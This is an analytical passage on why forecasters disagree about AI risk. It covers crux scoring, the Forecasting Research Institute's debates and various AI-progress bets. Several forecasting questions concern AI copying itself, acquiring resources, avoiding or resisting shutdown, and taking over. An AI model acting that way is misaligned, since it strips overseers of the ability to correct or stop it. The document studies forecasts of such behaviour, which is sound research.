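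Their disagreement is currently about 1.28. It would vanish if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. Their odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 average out to even odds, so the expected disagreement is about 0.77 and the VOD is about 0.52. Learning the answer would therefore reduce their disagreement by about 40% on average.

This would not be a double crux, because nothing about AGI would change Alice's forecast. The result also depends heavily on the 50% weight, which neither person thinks is correct. Alice's estimate implies that they will almost certainly end up agreeing, while Bob's implies that AGI almost certainly won't arrive and their disagreement will grow.

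A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux. The same formula applies to the earlier example of a laboratory doubling its pace, where the sceptic started at 10% and the proponent at 80%.

| Crux | Disagreement now | If it happens | If it does not | Weight on it happening | VOD | Share of disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives | 1.28 | 0 | 1.53 | 50% | 0.52 | 40% |
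| Doubled pace; both call it 5% likely under the input-driven view | 1.09 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 25% | 0.25 | 23% |
| Doubled pace; sceptic calls it 50% likely under that view | 1.09 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 50% | −0.36 | −33% |

The doubled pace is a convergent crux if the two people agree about the likelihoods and a divergent one if they don't. So they can use VOD to spot a bad test before they run it, provided they give honest conditional forecasts.

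The Forecasting Research Institute suspects that no single question is likely to close a large disagreement, because people who had such a question would already disagree less. Mathematically, though, a large disagreement can depend almost entirely on one forecast about the near future. In another of the Institute's invented examples, two people put the risk of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would move to 90% if AI caused extremely fast economic growth by 2030, and both would fall below 1% if it didn't. The first person gives that growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%, so learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement.

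### How reliable are the scores?

The scores depend on people's forecasts, and small conditional probabilities are hard to estimate. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 0.1% and gives a crux a 1% chance of happening. If the sceptic would then raise the risk to 1%, the question scores 1.8% of the maximum. If the sceptic would raise it to 2%, the question scores 5.4%. Few people can tell those two forecasts apart in ten minutes, but choosing the higher one triples the score and could move the question from the middle of a ranking to the top.

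Some people give answers that contradict each other. For example, someone might put the risk at 0.1% but give a 15% chance to a crux that would raise it to 1%, which implies a risk of at least 0.15%. Rosenberg and colleagues discarded 13 responses, about 2% of the total, for inconsistencies like this.

Spending more time on a question can even change whether an event raises or lowers the forecast risk. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said the two escalating disasters would raise the risk to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, below the group's starting point of 25%. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, perhaps because some people expected disasters to provoke a strong response while others took them as a sign that control was failing.

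People may also be poor at predicting how they will react to evidence. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but three of them lowered their forecasts during the project, citing the growing policy response to AI. Forecasters get little feedback to help them improve, because nobody can check a forecast that assumes a crux happened if the crux never happens.

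Two people may also imagine different events when they read the same question. Asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a concerned person might picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures a harmless laboratory demonstration that technically meets the criteria. Their conditional forecasts would suggest that they disagree about the evidence, even though they might react identically to either event. Similarly, a proponent of the self-acceleration view might imagine a laboratory doubling its pace because AI invented better training methods, while a sceptic imagines a single round of engineering savings. Precise criteria reduce this problem but do not remove it.

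With this wording, people can also confuse what an event causes with what it reveals. Strict AI regulation might reduce risk, but its adoption might also be a sign that something alarming had happened. Most participants seem to have included what the event would reveal, which is the right approach for choosing indicators. Their answers are therefore weak evidence about whether a policy would help.

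With only 11 people in each group, many of the rankings were unreliable. The researchers tested them by repeatedly drawing groups of 11 at random from the same participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. The sceptics' top question beat each of the others in about 75% of these samples, but the order of many lower questions was mostly due to chance.

The Institute scored each crux separately, although many are related. For example, evaluators are more likely to find AI seeking power in a world where AI can also write and deploy new AI systems. Participants did not forecast what they would think if several cruxes happened together, so adding up the scores is not valid. Related cruxes could be worth far less together than the sum of their scores.

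Cruxes can also provide more information together than the sum of what each provides alone. Suppose progress will compound if and only if r is above 1 and there is no compute bottleneck. Someone who gives each condition an independent 50% chance would forecast a 25% chance of compounding progress. Learning about either condition alone would provide 38% of the maximum information, but learning about both would settle the question. Conditional trees can capture some of this effect, because interviewees judge each event on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.

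## Did adversarial collaboration bring forecasters of AI risk closer together?

Forecasters who disagree about AI risk have twice spent months trying to persuade each other in projects organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, and neither project brought them much closer. The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants forecast and debated in four stages, according to a summary Hadshar wrote with the Institute, and had incentives to forecast accurately and argue persuasively.

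Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the near future, but this did not help them agree about extinction.

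Some readers blamed the tournament itself. Two participants had seen problems firsthand: Peter McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and Damien Laird saw discussion dwindle over the months. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before. So in April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with far fewer people and much more contact between them.

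### The 2023 collaboration

The Institute recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The Institute found some of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other material on AI risk. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Moderators led about 35 one-hour video calls between sceptics and concerned participants, and stepped in on the online forum when arguments became combative. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned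 participant for 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. (An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.) By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap shrank from 24.9 to 19.9 percentage points.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but the debate itself may have had little to do with this. Three of the six gave the policy response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to react. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly because public attitudes had shifted. Of the other three, one had thought more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover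 that falls short of it, and one gave no reason.

Five of the sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, away from the concerned group's forecasts. Since all 22 people joined the debate, there is no way to tell how their forecasts would have changed over the same two months without it.

The disagreement also did not depend on whether a few people might survive. When the Institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. The ratio between them is smaller than the ratio between 25% and 0.1%, but the gap in percentage points is wider.

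Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published a journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025. Its subtitle refers to exploring the "limits" of adversarial collaboration, where the original report's subtitle had "potential and pitfalls".

### The most promising crux

The crux that did most to bring people together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find, by the end of 2030, that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this was the best available crux for 49, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together.

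Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, while Yael, who was concerned, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
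| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The compromise between their two estimates of the crux is 22%. Using that weight, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that learning the answer would remove 5.35% of the pair's disagreement, shrinking the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average. But the 5.35% refers to a logarithmic measure of disagreement, and they seem to have applied it to the 22.7-point gap. Averaging the two possible gaps gives about 21.7. Either way, the best crux from two months of work would bring this pair about one point closer.

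Yael and Blake would move closer together if 2030 ends without evaluators finding that AI has these abilities, because Yael would become less worried. If evaluators do find them, Yael would become more worried, Blake would hardly react, and the gap would grow to 30 points. The crux therefore gives the concerned group a reason to relax a little after 2030, but it gives someone like Blake almost no reason to become more worried. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake to such a finding, raising their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance.

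The crux would also move some pairs further apart, because people disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. Most thought it would be, but some concerned participants said it would reassure them that evaluators could catch the problem in time. One sceptic replied that AI might have the abilities only "in a very weak" form, and that the discovery would lead people to work harder on safety.

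### Cruxes about AI improving itself

Three of the project's questions are closely related to the dispute about self-acceleration. In one, the Institute asked whether the computing power needed for top performance in a major area of AI, such as language, would fall 100-fold within a month by 2030. For comparison, OpenAI measured a 44-fold fall in image recognition over seven years. Both groups tended to think that such a sudden gain would be possible only if AI had found extraordinary ways to improve its own efficiency.

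Another question was about AI creating and deploying new AI software on its own, and the third was about AI's ability to write code. The table gives each group's median answers, along with those for a question about mathematics. The last column gives the share of disagreement that the answer would remove for the median pair, with a minus sign where it would add to it.

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Concerned group's risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no | Disagreement removed |
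|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold efficiency gain in a month | 15% | 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.30% / 0.10% | 1.4% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.10% | 1.6% |
| AI coding | 65% | 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | −1.0% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% | −1.6% |

The 100-fold gain had the second-highest median value of discrimination (VOD) of all the cruxes, but it comes only eighth when the Institute ranks questions by the share of disagreement they would remove. It was the best crux for just three of the 121 pairs. The question about AI creating new AI software was the best crux for seven pairs, the highest number for any question except the one about AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Every concerned participant said that AI creating new AI software would increase their estimate of the risk.

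Coding was a poor crux for a different reason. Both groups already expected AI to do well at it, and the median sceptic would have given the same forecast whatever happened. Only a surprising failure would have brought the medians closer, by making the concerned group less worried. Such a failure now seems unlikely, since Narayanan and Kapoor found in 2026 that AI agents were doing all the engineering in research projects unaided.

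Someone looking for tests of self-acceleration could easily misread these scores, because the participants were forecasting catastrophe. A person could become convinced that AI progress compounds and still think people will keep AI under control, or could expect a catastrophe from AI that improves at a steady pace. If AI started creating and deploying new AI software on its own, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe only from about 0.1% to 0.2%. But the Institute did not ask how much this would change the sceptics' expectations about the pace of progress.

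The two effects can be very different. Imagine a forecaster who gives the self-acceleration view a 30% chance of being right. They think the 100-fold gain has a 45% chance of happening if that view is right and 2% if it is wrong. They put the risk of catastrophe at 33% if the view is right and 22% if it is wrong, and think the gain is relevant to that risk only as evidence of self-acceleration.

These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the concerned group's medians, which are a 15% chance of the 100-fold gain and a 25% risk of catastrophe, rising to 32% if the gain happens. Seeing the gain would raise this forecaster's confidence in self-acceleration from 30% to 91%, but their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by only seven points. The question's value of information (VOI) is 24% of the maximum for self-acceleration and about 0.35% for catastrophe. So a question near the bottom of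 the Institute's rankings could still be an excellent test of whether AI progress is accelerating itself.

The 100-fold gain has weaknesses as a test, though. Researchers might achieve it in one area with a single clever idea, which would be a one-time improvement. Like other dramatic events, it is also unlikely enough that most people would learn little by waiting for it.

### A crux that has since resolved

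The mathematics question was whether AI would solve a new problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by 2030. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, instead of a traditional paper (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

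A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

Whether "AI" solved the problem depends on how much human help is allowed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a *Quanta Magazine* article that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A strict reading of the question might exclude a proof that an expert and an AI worked out together. But according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal OpenAI model had already solved another of the seven Millennium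 Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. On any reasonable reading, therefore, AI has solved problems of this standard, more than three years before the deadline.

Neither group expected the mathematical breakthrough. Surprisingly, the sceptics were less wrong, since they gave it a 20% chance and the concerned group gave it 10%. In the invented example of a laboratory doubling its pace, by contrast, the proponent of self-acceleration expected the striking event.

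Going by the participants' own conditional forecasts, the proof should barely change their views. The median concerned participant had put the risk at 20% if AI solved such a problem and 23.8% if it didn't, while the median sceptic had put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. By those medians, the gap is now about four points smaller than it would have been if AI had failed. The question still counted as a divergent crux because both groups thought failure was more likely.

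The proof doesn't separate the two views of AI progress very well either. Proofs are easy to check, and even Narayanan and Kapoor expect quick gains on tasks with easily checked results. A better test would be a result that one side thinks AI cannot achieve without compounding progress. Most of the other cruxes will not resolve until 2030.

### How accurate were the forecasters?

If one side had been much better at predicting recent events, people might have a reason to trust its longer-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares accuracy on the 38 questions, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament, whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart,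 a difference that was not statistically significant.

On AI, however, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
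| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for an Olympiad gold medal was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. AI reached the standard in 2025.

The four outcomes are not independent. Language models became much better at reasoning than people expected, and this probably explains most of the surprise on all four. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios would favour the experts' expectations about AI by about 65 to 1, which is therefore far too strong. A fairer ratio might be closer to that of a single outcome, between 2 and 4.

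The experts may also have done better on AI because they were more optimistic about technology in general. On climate technology, that optimism made them less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The machines actually captured 0.01 million.

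Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals. The Institute found no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their views on existential risk. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because there were few questions about AI and the differences in accuracy were small. But neither side can yet point to the tournament as proof that it understands the long-term risks better.

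Forecasters have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several AI tests. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters were further off on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where they expected 60% and AI reached 72.6%, and on Cybench, where they were off by 20 points. All three forecasts were too low. Good forecasts of next year's scores would help someone writing a test say which results would be surprising. They provide little evidence about whether progress compounds, because a forecaster can extend a trend accurately without knowing what causes it.

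The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. *Introducing LEAP* describes early results in which experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how quickly. Because the survey is repeated, it could show whether forecasts converge as evidence comes in, which an eight-week project cannot do.

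The results of surveys like this depend heavily on how researchers word and report the questions. The Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after a reader found an error in its handling of a question that asked people to predict others' judgements. A later dispute concerned a February 2026 survey that asked, among other things, when AI would beat superforecasters on the Institute's own forecasting test. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the Institute's summary gave a very different impression from the full report. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because its business is human superforecasting.

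### Why did they not converge?

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the disagreement in the 2023 collaboration. In a survey at the end, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and both groups described their opponents' arguments much as the opponents did. Most participants were also satisfied with the other group. However, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out, the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival would require many things to go right.

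That argument leads to a different way of calculating the risk. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi thought the sceptics treated success as the default. They listed the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, then multiplied the probabilities. If four things have to go wrong and each has a 20% chance given the earlier ones, the risk is 0.16%. Teshi's side treated failure as the default and listed what would have to go right. If survival requires three things and each has a 90% chance, the risk is 27%.

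This could also explain why single events had so little effect on the sceptics. If one of the four things went wrong, someone using the first calculation would raise their estimate of the risk fivefold, but only to 0.8%. They would come close to the concerned group's estimate only if several of the things went wrong or if they framed the problem differently.

The two groups also trusted different people. The most informative near-term question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried about AI. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. Of all the project's cruxes, this second question was expected to widen disagreement the most, by about 10% for the median pair. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered it would ignore the researchers' change of mind. One explained that if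 the researchers' reasoning was unconvincing now, a change in their views should not matter much either.

Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because people treat their peers' opinions as a sign of new evidence, not because they want to conform. Either way, opponents should avoid tests that rely on what one side's experts conclude.

An event can also be a poor test when the groups disagree about how likely it is. For example, the median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, while the median sceptic gave a 2% chance. The lowest forecast in the concerned group, 15%, was above the highest among the sceptics, 11.2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk and four thought it would make no difference. Some took it to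 mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, while others took it to mean that AI was becoming dangerous. The question was therefore among the most divergent in the project, although it was very informative to the concerned group.

The project may have missed better cruxes. When Rosenberg and colleagues picked the best question for each person separately, the median concerned participant would get 5.3% of the maximum possible information from their question, and the median sceptic would get 9.5%. These scores are higher than those for any near-term question across a whole group, so different people may need different tests. But they are probably too high, because picking each person's best score from more than 30 rough estimates tends to select overestimates. The Institute has suggested that future projects use a smaller group of people who work well together, and give them more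 time, research support and meetings in person.

Readers of the announcement also discussed why the concerned group gave more weight than the sceptics to long theoretical arguments. One commenter suggested that anyone predicting a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the other side. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that an argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records is probably not good enough. That is a reasonable point, but superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved within about two years. Their record is much weaker evidence about what AI will do by 2100, especially since they later underestimated AI more than the experts did.

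The long horizon also made the disagreement harder to resolve, because participants were looking for signs by 2030 of something that might happen at any time before 2100. A sceptic whose estimate starts near 0.1% also cannot consistently expect it to change much. In some ways, the groups agreed more about the distant future. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The concerned group expected most of that danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected it to be spread over the centuries.

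Part of this difference may come from disagreement about whether AI progress accelerates itself. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

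If progress compounds, a delay of centuries is hard to explain, because AI that can do nearly all mental work could also do most AI research. The sceptics expected such a delay because some important tasks might still require people, robots might improve slowly, AI might run out of useful training data, and society might choose not to deploy it widely. The first reason resembles the Amdahl's law argument for a one-time speed-up, while a decision not to deploy AI would have nothing to do with r. The project did not ask participants to separate these reasons, and the Institute said it still wanted to investigate the sceptics' expectations about superintelligence.

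## Have rival AI forecasters agreed in advance on what they expect to see?

People who disagree about the pace of AI progress have tried several times to say in advance where their expectations differ, and found it surprisingly hard.

### A long search for a bet

In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, debated "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yudkowsky thought AI might suddenly become able to change the world, perhaps because of one clever idea, with few economic signs beforehand. Christiano expected fast but continuous progress, with AI transforming the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

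Neither of them held the input-driven view. Christiano expected progress to run perhaps twice as fast once AI did most of the research, and to accelerate from there. Both expected this feedback, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would take hold.

Christiano offered to bet on almost any measurable quantity in AI. In the transcript by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky predicts that he would point to a trend, Christiano would bet on it continuing, and he would protest that he expected the same. Each thought his own theory predicted the present-day world, so each would forecast the next few years by extending the same trends.

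The researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested choosing a set of performance measures and betting on how many would break upwards from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but doubted they could agree on what counted as a break. He also expected companies to keep hitting whatever benchmarks they aimed at, even if the scores stopped reflecting real ability.

Yudkowsky instead tried working backwards from the end. He would concede that the world looked more like Christiano's if a company spent $10 trillion training one model, or if fairly good programmers earned $20 million a year. But these events had no deadline, and he had no way to win.

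One of their proposals can now be checked. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world economy was growing steadily at 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was above 90%, but Yudkowsky put it at 40% to 65%, depending on how much time was left, because he was unsure that the proof would come before the end of the world. A proof has come while world growth is still far below 7%. If it counts as a machine proof despite the human help, the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of only 1.2 to 2. Christiano had also said that the proof would not surprise him much, because 7% growth would come late.

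They disagreed more clearly about the size of single improvements. Christiano said he would be surprised if an innovation helped more than quadrupling spending on computing power. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, had already passed that mark in machine translation, where it cut the computing power needed roughly a hundredfold for English to German and tenfold for English to French. Christiano expected such large gains to become rarer as more people worked on each problem, while Yudkowsky expected more of them. This disagreement could have tested how software progress happens, but they never agreed on which measures would count.

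Yudkowsky and Christiano's argument about EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, shows why it matters to state predictions in advance. Christiano and Yudkowsky record that Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view. By one estimate, EfficientZero's predecessor would have needed about four times as much data to play as well. Christiano replied that few people had worked on this benchmark. He guessed that results on it had already improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising. He might have said the same before the result if asked, but he had not, so Yudkowsky had no reason to be impressed.

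### The Olympiad bet

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed on only one bet, which was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano had started at 4%, but raised his estimate after looking at old exam papers and finding that four correct answers out of six were sometimes enough for gold.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022), Christiano also stated how the result would change his mind, which forecasters seldom do. A gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard" (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to about 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A silver or bronze would not change either probability.

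If Yudkowsky's figure is taken as exactly 16%, a gold medal would double the odds in his favour, which is as much evidence as one six in Good's loaded-die example. Failure to win gold would have shifted the odds towards Christiano by a factor of 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. To be consistent, Christiano would have had to lower his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%. Because he thought a gold medal unlikely, the question's value of information (VOI) for him was only about 1.3% of the maximum.

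Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make some extremely surprising predictions. They found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. Christiano offered a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could collect on such a bet only once the world had less than four years left.

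AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad in July 2025. The wording of the bet had been open to dispute. Yudkowsky had spoken of AI having the ability by the end of 2025, while the later terms required a system built before the exam. Christiano hoped they could settle any dispute directly. Traders on Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued over whether a new model that aced the 2024 exam would count. The market was to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged success, and Christiano did.

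The result is very weak evidence about self-acceleration. Christiano had warned beforehand that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and progress there could reveal little about fields with heavy investment. A former Olympiad medallist noted that a program could solve some problems by brute-force algebra. At the 2015 Olympiad, such a program might have scored 35 points out of 42 without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

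The more basic problem is that both men already expected AI to speed up its own development. A medal is evidence of what a model can do, but not of whether people, chips or earlier models produced that ability. Someone weighing the self-acceleration view against the input-driven view would have had little reason to think a medal more likely under one than the other. When the bet resolved, one reader of Christiano's post admitted to having lost track of what the disagreement had been about.

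### Different futures, the same next few years

The disagreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is much closer to the one about self-acceleration. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET. They tried to find strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

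Carlini then brought the two groups together to write about what they agreed on. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, November 2025) lists 11 points of agreement, about half of them on policy. Several depend on "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply.

| Subject | What both groups expect | Where they part |
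|---|---|---|
| Partly automated AI research | Research speeds up, but not dramatically, because the remaining parts hold it back | Whether full automation would make progress accelerate sharply |
| Benchmarks | AI may beat the best humans on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unreliable at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether developers will fix this within about ten years or take much longer |
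| Strong AGI | Probably not before 2029 | Median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 in the first group; not "anytime soon" in the second |
| Work | People still do most jobs in early 2029 | Whether humans will still be better at many jobs in 50 years |

*AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think no company can build strong AGI in the laboratory alone. They think it would require a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace of progress no matter how good research methods became.

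Where the two groups agree about the near future, the outcome will do little to show which group is right. Each group is fairly confident in its own view, so its forecast of an event is close to the probability of that event if its view is right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one group gives an 80% chance that AI will beat most existing benchmarks by 2028 and the other gives 75%. If AI did beat them, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.07, enough to move an undecided person from 50% to 52% confidence in the first group's view. Ten independent events of this kind would not quite double the odds, and real benchmark results are far from independent.

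So agreeing about the next few years mostly postpones the test until AI research is largely automated, which could take a long time. If people remain essential to research, Kapoor and Narayanan can say that events are going as they expected, but *AI 2027* can still be defended on the grounds that the decisive condition has not yet been met.

The shared forecast about research is also vague, because neither group put a number on "dramatically". METR later estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled, which could be the modest speed-up both groups predicted or already something more. Even a rough threshold would have made clear which it was.

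A benchmark result could even widen the disagreement between the two groups. *AI 2027* treats RE-Bench and HCAST, two tests of research and software work, as important evidence about how close AI is to automating its own development. Kapoor and Narayanan think that high scores on such tests do not mean the underlying job will be easy to automate. A perfect score might therefore change the first group's forecasts a lot and the second's very little.

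The groups can also be wrong together. They agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. OpenAI's mathematical results from October 2026 already make that forecast look mistaken, if mathematics counts as science. Neither group gave a probability, so we can't calculate whose forecast was worse.

Lifland objected to a claim on the blog Second Thoughts that the two views make the same predictions until strong AGI arrives. He said this would mean nobody could learn anything before then. The blog's author softened the claim to say that the predictions do not diverge "much". Lifland expects plenty of evidence before strong AGI, but thinks people will have to interpret it carefully and run experiments to produce more. He worries that without obvious, conclusive evidence, they may not change their minds at all.

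At the end of the joint article, the two groups said they were working on metrics to distinguish their predicted futures in advance. Judging by their titles, none of the posts that the AI Futures Project published on its blog between December 2025 and early October 2026 presents these metrics.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* authors have graded their own scenario, which contains many dated predictions but was never exactly their forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed, and that its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By the time they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI was 2028, while Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. AI progress could therefore be slower than the scenario describes and still be as fast as most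 of them expected.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace by the end of 2025. They averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%.

The individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 66% of the expected pace measured against the originally published curve, which contained an error, and at 104% against a central curve from the same model.

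Lifland and Kokotajlo also reported that AI's speed-up of AI research, which they call "uplift", was behind the pace they had predicted. Second Thoughts called this measure the most important part of the forecast and reported that uplift was only 17% of what Lifland and Kokotajlo had predicted. In their replies, both accepted the number but disputed that interpretation of it.

Invented figures can illustrate their explanation. Suppose the authors believed in April 2025 that AI was making research 1.30 times as fast, and expected this to reach 1.60 by the end of the year. They later decide that the true figures were 1.05 in April and 1.35 in December. Measured from their original April estimate, the speed-up rose by 0.05 instead of 0.30, which is 17% of the predicted pace. Measured from the corrected estimate, it rose by the full 0.30. Kokotajlo's point is that the speed-up grew at about the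 rate they expected, but from a lower starting point.

He is right that 17% is a poor measure of how fast AI's contribution was growing. Lifland confused the matter by writing that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, when a score of 17% means 83% slower. But the correction also counts against the scenario, because its authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping with research, and that help drives everything that happens later in the scenario. A METR trial they had not seen when they published found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

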